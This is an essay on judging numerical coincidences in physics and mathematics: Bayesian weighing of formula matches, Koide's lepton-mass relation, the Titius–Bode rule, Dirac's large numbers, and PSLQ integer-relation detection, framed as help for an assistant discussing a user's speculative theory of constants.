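The prior odds of a match depend on more than the formula's complexity. Good distinguishes the probability of coming across a certain number in physics formulas, which he calls the "preprior", from the probability that the number equals the measured constant. The second also depends on whether the constant has a short formula at all. Sean Carroll's argument about quantum corrections is evidence against a short formula for α, and so is a search by Vanchurin, whose program tried every expression with up to six operations on π, e and 1 and found none within the uncertainty of α. Both priors in the table use an illustrative chance that a short formula exists, even as an approximation. The generous prior assumes 1 in 10 and counts π once, while the strict prior assumes 1 in 1,000 and counts every symbol.

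| Claim | Weight of evidence (bans) | Odds with generous prior | Odds with strict prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4π³ + π² + π, exact | −46 million | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 6π⁵, exact | −250 billion | effectively zero | effectively zero |
| 4π³ + π² + π, good to 0.1% | 3.2 | 1 to 31 | 1 to 9 million |
| 6π⁵, good to 0.1% | 3.1 | 1 to 45 | 1 to 4,500 |
| 4π³ + π² + π, good to 2.2 parts per million | 5.7 | 10 to 1 in favour | 1 to 29,000 |
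| 6π⁵, good to 19 parts per million | 4.7 | about even | 1 to 120 |

A hopeful user could get the 10 to 1 in good faith by using Good's scoring and making the most favorable choice at each step. In the last two rows, however, the width of the smudge comes from the gap itself. The middle two rows use a width of a tenth of a percent, about the usual size of a correction in electromagnetism, and both formulas are then unlikely even with the generous prior.

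Counting the alternative formulas can check these priors. With 25 families of formulas and 20 constants, there were 500,000 pairings of a formula with a constant, which is equivalent to 5.7 bans. This cancels the evidence from the match, which is at most 5.7 bans, so the odds end up close to the chance that any such law exists. The assistant can give the user this range and explain which assumptions change it.

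A user who looks for a correction to 6π⁵ may find one that Good already tried. Multiplying by α′/α gives 1836.15070, within about one part in a million of the measured ratio. Good couldn't decide how much to deduct for the extra factor, which he thought would require a self-contradictory explanation. The result was 54 standard deviations from the measured value then and is about 62,000 away now.

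### When recurrences add up

The user's main argument is that there are two matches and both contain π. If two matches are independent, their Bayes factors multiply, so their weights in bans add. Independence here means that knowing about the first match wouldn't lead us to expect the second unless the theory were true.

Good extended his neutron formula to six more pairs of particles that also differ by one up quark in place of a down quark. For each pair, he expected the relative mass difference to be a whole number times 136α′/720. The measured multiples included 47.95, 1.94 and 2.974. None of these matches is strong evidence alone, since any number is fairly close to a whole number, and the six Bayes factors ranged from 0.8 to 7. Their product, however, is 211. After Good divided the prior by 5 to account for the wider claim, the extra matches raised his odds to between 100 and 2,000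 to 1.

The wider claim includes the neutron formula, so it also failed as an exact claim. Good's own analysis contained two warning signs. He left out an eighth pair, whose multiple was 0.26, on the grounds that it contains the much heavier bottom quark. He also noticed that the multiples for the other seven pairs tended to fall just short of whole numbers, by a combined 2.8 sigma.

One more pair, the Λ and Σ⁰ particles, has a multiple of 50.02, but this match adds no evidence because it follows from two steps Good had already counted. Those were 48 from Λ to Σ⁺ and 2 from Σ⁺ to Σ⁰. Since the masses are similar, the two steps together had to come to about 50.

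A shared choice causes the same problem as a shared measurement. Suppose the user had tried theories based on e, the golden ratio and π, and kept π because both of its formulas matched well. The two matches would then be the reason for choosing π, so they couldn't also count as later tests of it.

The measured values of α and the mass ratio don't depend on each other, so the weights of the shell theory's two formulas add. With a width of a tenth of a percent, each formula has a Bayes factor of about 1,400, or about 2 million for the pair. But the second formula adds its own free choices, the 6 and the 5, and a separate uncertainty about whether a short formula exists. Even the generous priors are 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 63,000, or 1 in 2.7 billion together. The odds that both formulas are real are therefore about 1 to 1,400, much worse than the 1 to 31 for the first alone. A second match helps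 a theory only if its Bayes factor is larger than the penalty for its own free choices.

The repeated π could reduce that penalty. For two related claims, Good adds the complexity of the first to the complexity of the second given the first. If the theory already requires π, using it in the second formula adds no complexity, which improves the odds for the pair by at most a factor of 55, back to about 1 to 25. But Good also says that complexity can depend on context. People who look for formulas like these routinely use π, so its reappearance is not surprising, and the actual improvement is much smaller.

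In physics, one recurring number did become strong evidence for atoms. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin listed 13 phenomena from which one can calculate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. If matter consisted of atoms, all 13 had to give the same answer, and they agreed within experimental error. Perrin's number came from measurements that could have disagreed, whereas the user put π into both formulas.

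### Myrvold's account of unification

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, works out what a theory gains by bringing separate facts together. He starts with how much one fact tells us about another:

I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [ P(e₂ given e₁) / P(e₂) ]

This is zero if the facts have nothing to do with each other. A hypothesis unifies them to the extent that assuming it makes this number larger, and he calls the increase U. If we measure support as the logarithm of the posterior probability divided by the prior, Bayes's theorem gives

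support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + U

Unification therefore counts as evidence in its own right, and nobody has to assume in advance that nature is simple.

Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, illustrates this with two reports of ten coin flips, both reading HHHTTHTHHT. Either someone flipped one fair coin ten times and reported the result twice, or someone flipped two fair coins ten times each. Each report alone has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under both hypotheses, so neither report favours either hypothesis. Together they have a probability of 1 in 1,024 if there was one coin and 1 in 1,048,576 if there were two. The Bayes factor in favour of one coin is therefore 1,024, or about 3 bans, and all of it comes from the agreement between the reports.

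Copernicus's system did something similar for the planets. Mars takes 1.88 years to go around the sky and appears to move backwards once every 2.14 years. In a bare Earth-centred system these are two separate settings. If the Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, the backward motion happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, which it must do every

1 / (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years

so either number gives the other.

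The shell theory also yields both of its numbers, as the user may point out, but a finished theory that implies two facts doesn't unify them in this sense. Once we assume the theory, both facts are already certain, so learning one can't make the other more probable. Myrvold therefore looks at theories before anyone has filled in their adjustable numbers. At that stage the shell theory's two formulas have separate coefficients and powers, and learning one formula's values gives no information about the other's, so U is zero.

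A better shell theory might use a single shell number, with say 1,000 possible values, to determine both constants. The measured α would then fix the shell number, and the chance of getting the mass ratio right would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. That would provide 3 bans of evidence, and the assistant can suggest aiming for such a theory.

### Does a common cause deserve extra credit?

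Many people feel a theory that posits a common cause deserves more support than this. The philosopher Marc Lange compares Einstein's theory that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light coincidentally behaves as if it did. Both make the same facts informative about each other, but Einstein's theory seems much better supported.

Myrvold answers that the evidence raises the probability of the coincidence hypothesis by the same factor, but its prior is much lower. In the coin example, the coincidence hypothesis is that there were two coins whose results happened to match. It gains a factor of 1,024 over the plain two-coin hypothesis, but its prior was 1,024 times smaller, so it ends up no more probable. He adds that a common cause isn't always the more probable explanation. If one disease would explain both of a patient's symptoms, and two other diseases would explain one symptom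 each just as well, the doctor should favour whichever is more common, the single disease or the pair.

*Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, argues that he leaves out a kind of evidence. Finding a unified theory of certain facts is informative when nobody expected that one could exist. Their example is special relativity, which brought mechanics and electromagnetism together without using the measured constants of one to predict those of the other. U therefore adds nothing to its support, but physicists had good reason to be surprised that any such theory was possible.

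To account for the surprise of finding a unified theory that fits the data, their model multiplies the odds against a unified truth by the chance that some such theory would have fitted even if the truth were not unified. In their example, a new unified theory has an 18 percent chance of being right when its existence is no surprise. If such a theory would have turned up only one time in ten without a unified truth behind it, that chance rises to 66 percent. For grand unification, Castellani and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3 percent of possible lists of particles would fit the required pattern. The known particles do fit, which would raise a prior of 3 percent for grand unification in general to about 49 percent.

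However, the surprise has to be justified. Castellani and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories also connect many facts, and that their believers are impressed by how well everything fits. But the tools for building such theories are so flexible that someone could almost always have built one that fit the facts, so the fit is no evidence that the theory is true.

Formulas made from small whole numbers and π are flexible in the same way. If a search has a 63 percent chance of finding a coincidental match as good as the user's formula for α, as in the count with 25 families and 20 constants, the match improves the odds that the formula is a real discovery by a factor of only about 1.6. A narrower count would make the match stronger evidence, but only if the user chose which formulas and constants to try before looking at the measured values.

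## Testing the formula on data it was not fitted to

The user has already seen the measured value of α, so they can no longer choose the shell theory's formula without knowing the answer. But they can still commit to the theory as it stands and then test its prediction for a number they haven't seen. If the prediction is right, the assistant doesn't have to guess how many formulas the user might have tried, because the user had settled on one before seeing the result.

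### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. The date of the measurement doesn't matter on this definition. Many people credit Einstein with predicting the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades, because he apparently didn't use it to construct general relativity. The user can therefore test the shell theory on a number from a reference table, as long as that number played no part in building the theory.

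Suppose a searcher picks one theory out of a million because it matches a constant. If the same theory, unchanged, then gives a second constant to an accuracy that chance would produce once in a thousand tries, the second match does not need to be discounted for the length of the search, because the searcher chose the theory using only the first constant.

The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the advantage of prediction to a statistical problem. Real data contain random errors, and a curve with enough adjustable numbers can follow the errors as well as the pattern. It then fits the old data beautifully and does badly on new data. To estimate how well a type of curve will predict, they use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

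score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting curve) − k

where k is the number of adjustable numbers. An extra adjustable number has to improve the fit by more than one unit to be worth having.

Suppose Penny builds a theory from half the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can calculate both theories' scores, Hitchcock and Sober see no further advantage in Penny's prediction. If we can't, her success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Fitting can also be harmless, as when someone measures a desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is about 150 centimetres wide.

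This argument covers only part of the shell theory's problem. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that the argument concerns the step from noisy measurements to a pattern, which is still far from a theory that explains the pattern. The user hasn't fitted noise, because the error in α is tiny, but has fitted three whole numbers, 4, 1 and 1, to a single measurement. If α had been different, the user would probably have found another, equally unfounded formula in π, whereas the tape measure would still have given the correct width if the desk had been wider.

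### The case against caring about the order

Several philosophers deny that prediction has any special value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who called it "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, while a lucky guess gains no support from having been made first. Bayes's theorem seems to support him, since it uses a prior probability and the probability of the data, but not when the hypothesis was proposed.

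Colin Howson gives an example in which data strongly support a hypothesis that was fitted to them. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a large number, putting each ticket back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share drawn. The example works because we already know that the tickets come from an urn. John Worrall argues more generally that data used to set a theory's adjustable number support that version of the theory only if we have independent reasons to believe the rest of it. Similarly, if the shells exist, the measured α determines their coefficients, but it doesn't show that they exist.

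The assistant can accept most of Keynes's argument. If it knew the right prior for 4π³ + π² + π, it wouldn't matter whether the formula came before or after the data. It doesn't know the right prior, which is why the odds for this formula as an approximation good to a tenth of a percent ranged from 1 to 31 down to 1 to 9 million. A prediction is valuable because its strength as evidence doesn't depend on knowing the right prior.

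### Koide's formula for the tau

At the end of 1981 the physicist Yoshio Koide found a relation between the masses of the electron, the muon and the tau, the heaviest of the three:

(m_e + m_μ + m_τ) / (√m_e + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

The ratio would be 1/3 if the three masses were equal and close to 1 if one were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is halfway between 1/3 and 1. *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations* (Saad, 2026) lists masses that give a numerator of 1883.099 MeV and a denominator of 53.1475², or 2824.66 MeV. The ratio is 0.666664, about 0.000003 below 2/3.

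Since the electron and muon masses are known very precisely, the relation can be solved for the tau:

m_τ = [2(√m_e + √m_μ) + √(3(m_e + m_μ + 4√(m_e m_μ)))]² = 1776.97 MeV

The measured tau mass at the time was 1784.2 ± 3.2 MeV, so the formula was 2.3 sigma off. *The strange formula of Dr. Koide* (Rivero and Gsponer, 2008) reports that Koide sent out a new version in January 1983 with a correction term that made it fit this measurement. In 1992 the BES experiment in Beijing used just 14 events to measure the mass far more precisely, and the correction turned out to be zero.

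The table also includes a rival formula from 1992, described in *Predicting the tauon mass* (2008), which gives 1776.80 MeV.

| Measurement | Tau mass (MeV) | Gap from Koide | Gap from rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1784.2 ± 3.2 | 2.3 sigma | – |
| BES, 1992 | 1776.9 +0.4/−0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.2 sigma | 0.2 sigma |
| Average, 2008 | 1776.84 ± 0.17 | 0.8 sigma | 0.2 sigma |
| Belle II, 2023 | 1777.09 ± 0.08 ± 0.11 | 0.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma |
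| Average used by Saad, 2026 | 1776.93 ± 0.09 | 0.4 sigma | 1.4 sigma |

In 2008 the rival formula looked better than Koide's. *Measurement of the τ-lepton mass with the Belle II experiment* (2023) made Koide's look better again, but the data don't exclude either formula.

Koide's ratio was already within 0.06 percent of 2/3 in 1982, but that agreement was a fit, made with whatever freedom Koide had. The later measurements are a real test. If the formula is exact, a measured tau mass 0.4 sigma from the prediction has a probability density of about 4.0 per MeV. Someone with only the 1982 measurement would have assigned about 0.0097 per MeV to that region. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, roughly 400, or about 120 if the 1982 uncertainty was twice the stated one. A reader who gave the formula 1 chance in 1,000 in 1982 should have raised that to between 10 and 30 percent. This estimate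 makes no allowance for other people's tau predictions that failed and were forgotten.

There is also a serious theoretical objection. Like α, a particle's mass depends on the energy at which it is defined, and the formula works for the masses of free particles, called pole masses. In *On the Koide-like Relations for the Running Masses of Charged Leptons*, Xing and Zhang calculated the ratio at the energy of the Z boson and got 0.66792, which is only 0.2 percent too high but far outside the measurement errors. Koide (2018), in *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?*, agrees that this is a problem. A theory of the usual kind would produce a relation between the energy-dependent masses, so the formula should fail for the pole masses, yet it holds for them.

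In 2009 Yukinari Sumino suggested that a new set of force-carrying particles could cancel the energy-dependent part. Koide has listed defects in this model, including unavoidable particle decays, and helped develop a modified version. Nobody has found the new particles, and people are still proposing mechanisms. Shulga's *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (2026) derives the relation from an internal circle but has to assume a key property of that circle. In *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration* (2026), Hübner notes that no symmetry of the Standard Model predicts the relation and declines to give an overall significance because the answer depends too strongly on the prior.

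*Pieces of the Flavour Puzzle* (2015), a review, makes the sceptical case that the chance of finding some simple relation this accurate is "relatively high". It gives an alternative formula in which a different combination of the three masses equals 11/12. At the energy of the Z boson, this formula does about as well as Koide's, since both put the tau mass roughly 20 MeV too low. With the pole masses, however, the alternative gives 1776.02 MeV, about 10 sigma below the measured value. Koide's formula works best with the pole masses, so the alternative isn't an equally good rival there. Nobody proposed the alternative before the tau's mass was known, either.

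Attempts to extend the formula are less convincing, because researchers can again choose which particles to include, how to define their masses, and how to combine them. Xing and Zhang find ratios of about 0.89 and 0.74 for the two families of quarks, and at most about 0.6 for neutrinos. *New sum rules of the Koide type* (2026) gets the second quark family to 2/3 by replacing each mass with its inverse. Hübner adds the charm quark to the three leptons and gets 0.4000025, very close to 2/5, but other standard definitions of the charm mass spoil the match. Rivero and Gsponer tried all six quarks at once. They squared the sum of the square roots of the masses and divided it by the sum of the masses, which should have given 1.5 but gave 1.572, almost exactly π/2. They cite this as a warning about how easy it is to match a beautiful number, and the assistant could pass that warning on to the user.

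Koide's formula can reasonably be considered an open question. It has passed a test that the shell theory hasn't undergone, but it has only one successful prediction and no accepted explanation.

### The Titius–Bode rule

A rule can also make successful predictions and still be wrong. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed a pattern in the distances of the planets from the Sun, which Johann Bode made famous. In units of the Earth's distance it is

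distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needs special treatment. Continuing the pattern to n = −1 gives 0.55, so the rule drops the second term and gives 0.4.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Known in 1766? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | yes |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | yes |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | yes |
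| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | no |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.5 | yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | no |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | no |

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and its distance from the Sun was 2 percent off the next one the rule predicted. This encouraged astronomers to look for a planet in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, where Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in 1801. Nobody had adjusted the rule to fit either of them. The rule's distances for the planets already known were off by up to 5 percent, so 5 percent is a fair tolerance for the new ones. If Ceres could have been anywhere between Mars and Jupiter, and Uranus anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as far out as Saturn, the chance of both being within 5 percent of the rule's distances was about 1 in 100. But the rule's distance for Neptune, discovered in 1846, is 29 percent too large.

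In a 1969 paper on Bode's law, I. J. Good judged that the evidence favoured a real regularity. Bradley Efron replied in 1971 that this conclusion depended on the null model, the assumption about how planets would be spaced if there were no law. Good had compared Bode's law with distances scattered more or less at random. Efron pointed out that the gaps between planets grow with distance from the Sun, and that a null model could include this feature without using Bode's numbers. Against that kind of null model, the law lost most of its advantage.

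Efron's objection also makes physical sense. Planets that orbit too close together disturb each other, so the systems that survive tend to have orbits spaced roughly in proportion to their size. A doubling rule will fit many such systems fairly well without being a law. The chance of 1 in 100 may also be too low, because a new planet was unlikely to be found close to the orbit of another.

Planets around other stars provided a larger test. In 2013, Timothy Bovaird and Charles Lineweaver fitted a more flexible version of the rule to dozens of systems, adding undiscovered planets where these improved the fit, and published predicted positions for more than a hundred of them. Chelsea Huang and Gáspár Bakos then searched data from the Kepler space telescope for 97 of these planets and found five candidates. Some of the others could be too small to detect or have orbits tilted out of view, so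 the result does not by itself disprove the rule, but Huang and Bakos concluded that its predictive power was questionable.

### Dirac's large numbers

The electrical attraction between a proton and an electron is about 2 × 10³⁹ times as strong as the gravitational attraction. The age of the universe is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ times as long as light takes to travel the classical radius of an electron. These numbers differ by a factor of about 20, a poor match by the standards of the shell theory, but Dirac suspected a connection because both are so large.

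He assumed that the two numbers always stay in proportion. The second grows as the universe ages, so the first has to grow as well, and he proposed that gravity is getting weaker. If the gravitational constant G falls in inverse proportion to the age of the universe, its present rate of change is

1 / (13.8 billion years) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹¹ per year

Physicists can test this by bouncing laser pulses off reflectors on the Moon, since a weaker G would make the Moon's orbit expand. These measurements limit any change in G to about one part in 10¹³ per year, hundreds of times less than Dirac's hypothesis requires. Dirac's match was very rough, but it led to a clearer test than the shell theory's match to two parts in a million because he said what would follow from it.

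The match may still have a cause. Carter argues that conventional physics can explain it in principle through the lifetimes of stars, which depend on the strength of gravity. Observers need stars, so they are likely to live when the age of the universe is close to the lifetime of a typical star. On this account, the two numbers are similar now but don't have to stay that way, and G can be constant.

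### What a mechanism adds

Carter also describes how Pascual Jordan found a correct pattern but gave the wrong reason for it. Jordan noticed that the largest common stars contain about 10⁵⁹ protons and neutrons, roughly the large number in Dirac's coincidence raised to the power 3/2. He concluded that matter must have been created in the form of whole stars. The ordinary theory of stars explains the pattern by a balance between gravity and pressure. A star's size depends on this balance, which gives a natural number of particles equal to 1/m³, where m is the mass of a proton or neutron in units built from G, ħ and c.

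Besides reproducing Jordan's number, this mechanism fixes the power at 3 before anyone counts the particles in a star. It also rules out normal stable stars with more than about a hundred times the natural number of particles, or less than a hundredth of it, so an astronomer could have refuted the theory by finding a star a million times too large. The same quantity gives the approximate mass above which a cold body collapses under its own gravity, a limit Jordan hadn't considered.

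The modified version of Sumino's model also makes testable predictions that Koide's formula alone does not. According to Koide, the model strictly forbids a muon from decaying into an electron and a photon, and it allows some of the new particles to be light enough for colliders to look for. A single confirmed muon decay of this kind would refute the model.

But a mechanism helps only if it leaves few choices open. Saad looked for matrices that could produce both Koide's formula and a newer relation for neutrinos, and found 400 combinations that agree with the measurements. With so many candidates, reproducing the formula is weak evidence for any one of them. If the user adds a story about how shells fold into powers of π, the assistant should ask which coefficients the story rules out.

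### Freezing the shell theory

The assistant can now help the user set up a test. First, the user writes down and dates the complete rule, including which shells a particle has, what coefficient each shell contributes, and which kind of mass or coupling the result refers to. Any later change creates a new theory, and the old theory's successes don't count as evidence for it. Koide's 1983 correction shows why this record is useful. He changed the formula because of a 2.3 sigma gap, but the original was better. A user whose theory misses by that much should leave it unchanged and wait for a better measurement.

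Next, the user names either the next digit of a number the theory already gives or a quantity it hasn't yet given. For Koide's formula, the next digit of the tau's mass is a good test. *New Physics Search at the CEPC* (2025) gives the formula's prediction as 1776.969027 MeV, with an uncertainty of 0.000036 MeV. According to *ECFA Higgs, electroweak, and top Factory Study* (2025), a proposed collider at CERN could measure the mass with a statistical precision of 0.9 parts per million, or about 0.0016 MeV. The predictions of Koide's formula and its 1992 rival differ by about 0.17 MeV, so the measurement would agree with at most one of them.

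The shell theory has already failed that test for both of its numbers, so only an approximate version is left. That version has to be tested on a new quantity, such as the muon-to-electron mass ratio. The user has to derive a value from the frozen rule, without choosing a new coefficient or power to fit the measured value.

The third step is to state which result would refute the theory. Suppose the user says that the theory is accurate to a tenth of a percent and that a larger error in the ratio would refute it. If the ratio could otherwise have been anywhere within a factor of ten, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a wrong theory has about 1 chance in 1,150 of passing. One success would move a reader who started at odds of 1 to 31 to about 37 to 1 in favour. A reader who started at 1 to 9 million would need three such successes to consider the theory more likely than not. With a tolerance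 of 10 percent, a wrong theory would have about a 1 in 11 chance of passing, so a success would mean very little.

Finally, the user looks the value up or has someone measure it. As Dellsén points out about accommodated data in general, people who collected data before anyone had proposed the hypothesis had no motive to bend them in its favour. A reference table has this advantage, because the physicists who measured the muon had never heard of the shell theory. However, the user may half remember that the ratio is about 206.77, and an AI assistant almost certainly has it in its training data, so either could unintentionally steer the derivation towards it. The safest approach is to have a program apply the frozen rule to a whole list of quantities chosen beforehand, and to report every result. If only one of ten predictions succeeds, the assistant has to count the exercise as another search.

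One neutrino formula is an example of a finished prediction. Experiments measure two differences between the squares of the neutrino masses. The relation that Saad combined with Koide's makes the smaller difference equal to (√2 − 1)⁴, or 0.02944, times the larger. *Another relation among the neutrino mass-squared differences?* (2026) rewrites it in the same form as Koide's formula, with 3/4 in place of 2/3. Since the larger difference is about 2.521 × 10⁻³ eV², the smaller should be 7.42 × 10⁻⁵ eV². The value Saad uses is about 1.5 percent higher, well within the uncertainty. Saad expects further data from JUNO, a neutrino detector in China, to be an important test. If the measured ratio settles more than three sigma away from 0.02944, the exact formula is wrong.

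### When no test is feasible

When a theory seems to give only numbers the user has already fitted, or its next test needs an instrument that nobody plans to build, the assistant should first check whether the theory has other testable consequences. A theory about particles usually has consequences for other particles, and the user may have left these out because the calculation was difficult. If the user built the theory from several constants, the assistant can also ask for a derivation that uses only some of them and see whether the rest follow.

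If no test is available, the odds stay where the earlier steps left them, because a theory gains no support from going unrefuted when nothing could have refuted it. The user can put the frozen rule in a public archive with a date, along with the precision a future experiment would need, so that a later measurement can count as a test. Until then, the assistant has no reason to suggest looking for more matches. The time would be better spent removing a free choice from the rule, which might produce a prediction.

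## Coincidences between mathematical constants

An assistant can calculate mathematical constants to as many digits as it needs, whereas a physicist may have to wait years for a measurement to add one digit to a particle's mass. Suppose the user with the shell theory offers e^π − π = 20 as a sign that atoms have twenty shells. Calculating the left side to ten digits gives 19.99909998, so the equation is false.

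Sigma is not useful for comparing mathematical constants, because they have no measurement error that could account for a difference. By Good's measure, a purely mathematical formula that isn't exact is infinitely many sigma out. The prior odds also matter less, because each extra matching digit adds about one ban (a factor of ten) of evidence against chance, so a hundred extra digits outweigh any reasonable prior. But two numbers that agree to a thousand digits can still differ at the next one, and only a proof can rule that out.

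### How PSLQ finds a formula

An integer relation among several numbers is a set of whole numbers, not all zero, for which

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + ... + aₙxₙ = 0

The golden ratio φ satisfies the integer relation 2φ − √5 − 1 = 0. The most widely used method for finding such relations is PSLQ, an algorithm by the mathematician Helaman Ferguson.

For two numbers, a procedure that goes back to Euclid is enough. Start with π and 1, and keep subtracting the nearest whole multiple of the smaller number from the larger:

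π − 3 = 0.14159

22 − 7π = 0.00885

355 − 113π = 0.00003

The remainders shrink and the coefficients grow without end because π is irrational. Starting with 22/7 instead of π would have made the second remainder exactly zero.

PSLQ repeatedly combines a list of numbers in whole multiples so that the results keep getting smaller. When it reaches a true relation, the smallest result suddenly drops to the limit of the computer's precision. Bailey and Borwein (2020), in *PSLQ*, use the size of this drop to judge how much to trust the relation, and say that a drop by a factor of 10²⁰ or more is rarely a false alarm.

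A PSLQ search that finds no relation is still informative, because it shows how large the coefficients of any remaining relation must be. Let ζ(s) be the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + .... Mathematicians knew three similar sums that give ζ(2), ζ(3) and ζ(4) when multiplied by 3, 5/2 and 36/17, and some suggested that ζ(5) would also have a simple multiplier. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* reports that if this multiplier solves a polynomial equation of degree 25 or less, the overall size of the equation's integer coefficients exceeds 2 × 10³⁷. The pattern almost certainly stops at ζ(4). The failed search led mathematicians to look for formulas with several terms, which they found.

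### The digit rule, with a real and a spurious example

If the coefficients can be as large as we like, some relation will always seem to fit. With n coefficients of d digits each, there are about 10^(n×d) combinations, and a few of them come very close to zero by chance, just as a few formulas in a long list come close to α. Bailey and Broadhurst therefore require at least n × d digits of precision, and say that PSLQ usually needs about 15 percent more to find a relation reliably.

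*The Ramanujan Library* (Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer, 2024) turns this into a score. The score is the number of matching binary digits divided by the total number of binary digits in the coefficients, counting one extra digit per coefficient for its sign. Chance produces scores near 1. In the paper's experiments, a cutoff of 2 comfortably separated chance results from real ones.

The manual of a free Python library, mpmath's *Number identification*, has an example of each kind. In the real one, PSLQ receives π and the angles arctan(1/2) to arctan(1/10), to 30 digits. It first returns arctan(1/2) = arctan(1/3) + arctan(1/7), which is true but doesn't contain π. Without arctan(1/3) and arctan(1/5), eight numbers are left, and PSLQ finds

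π = 8 arctan(1/2) − 4 arctan(1/7)

The coefficients are 1, −8, 4 and five zeros. They contain 8 binary digits, and the signs add another 8. Thirty decimal digits are about 100 binary digits, so the score is about 100/16, or roughly 6.

The proof takes one line. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, and

(2 + i)² × (7 − i) = 25 + 25i

The angles of 2 + i, 7 − i and 25 + 25i are arctan(1/2), −arctan(1/7) and π/4. Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, and (2 + i)²(7 − i) = 25 + 25i, so 2 arctan(1/2) − arctan(1/7) = π/4. Multiplying by 4 gives π = 8 arctan(1/2) − 4 arctan(1/7).

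The spurious example comes from asking mpmath to identify π with only 15 digits of precision. It returns a product of fractional powers of 2, 3, 5 and 7. Taking logarithms and clearing the fractions turns this into an integer relation:

117 ln π = 176 ln 2 + 20 ln 3 + 105 ln 5 − 92 ln 7

Finding five coefficients of up to three digits takes at least 15 digits of precision, and only 15 were available. The two sides differ by 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so about 35 binary digits match, while the coefficients and signs take 39 to write down, which gives a score of 35/39, or 0.9. The formula gives 3.14159265359045, while π is 3.14159265358979, and at 30 digits mpmath no longer returns the formula. With a thousand digits, the real relation would score about 200, and the spurious one would still score 0.9.

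Sometimes a known theorem makes even the extra digits unnecessary. The manual also gives a polynomial that is almost zero at π:

95π⁴ − 545π³ + 863π² − 183π − 298 ≈ 0.000000000014

Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so this cannot be exactly zero.

### Close for a reason, but not equal

The digit rule only guards against chance. Some false equations agree far beyond chance because something forces the two sides close together without making them equal. Borwein and Borwein (1992), in *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud*, offer readers twelve such equations to judge. Five are true, and the other seven are false but correct to at least 30 digits. One of the false ones is

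Σ ⌊n tanh π⌋ / 10ⁿ = 1/81

where the sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3, ... and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. The two sides agree for 267 digits.

*Close but no cigar* (2021) explains why. The number tanh π is about 0.99627, so n tanh π is slightly less than n and rounds down to n − 1. If this held for every n, the sum would be exactly 1/81. But the shortfall grows by about 0.00373 each time n increases by 1, and it passes 1 at n = 269. From there the rounding gives n − 2, and the sum's 269th decimal place is 6, where 1/81 has a 7.

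Another of their equations is out of reach of ordinary calculation:

(1/a) × Σ e^(−n²/a²) = √π, with a = 100,000

Here n runs over all whole numbers, positive and negative. Calkin and Gallagher (2024) square the left side to approximate π correctly to more than 42 billion digits. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023) explain in *Dubious Identities* that the sum approximates the area under a bell curve by cutting it into very thin strips. The true area is √π, and strips this thin give almost exactly that value.

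An assistant can find the error in this equation by changing a. With a = 1, the sum is 1.77264, while √π is 1.77245. A formula known since the nineteenth century gives the error for every a. The error is always positive and roughly 2√π × e^(−π²a²), so the equation is also false for a = 100,000. A digit score would not have revealed the error, because the equation would score enormously high.

Near-integers have similar explanations. The best known is

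e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925...

It comes from the j-function, which number theorists have studied since the nineteenth century and which one can write as

j = 1/q + 744 + 196884q + 21493760q² + ...

For one particular input connected with 163, q equals −1/e^(π√163) and j is exactly −640320³. Rearranging gives

e^(π√163) ≈ 640320³ + 744 − 196884/e^(π√163)

The first two terms are whole numbers, and the third is only 7.5 × 10⁻¹³.

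Good similarly observes that e^((π/3)√67) is very nearly 5,280, the number of feet in a mile. For 67 the value of j is −5280³, so e^(π√67) is close to 5280³ + 744, whose cube root is 5280.0000089. This explains why the number is so close to an integer, but its match with the mile is an accident of English measurement.

Even the user's e^π − π has a partial explanation, though it has nothing to do with shells. An exact identity from the same area of mathematics implies that e^π is close to 8π − 2. Subtracting π leaves 7π − 2, which is near 20 because π is near 22/7.

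### Monstrous moonshine

The coefficient 196884 also appears in the most famous numerical coincidence in modern mathematics. In 1978 John McKay noticed that

196884 = 196883 + 1

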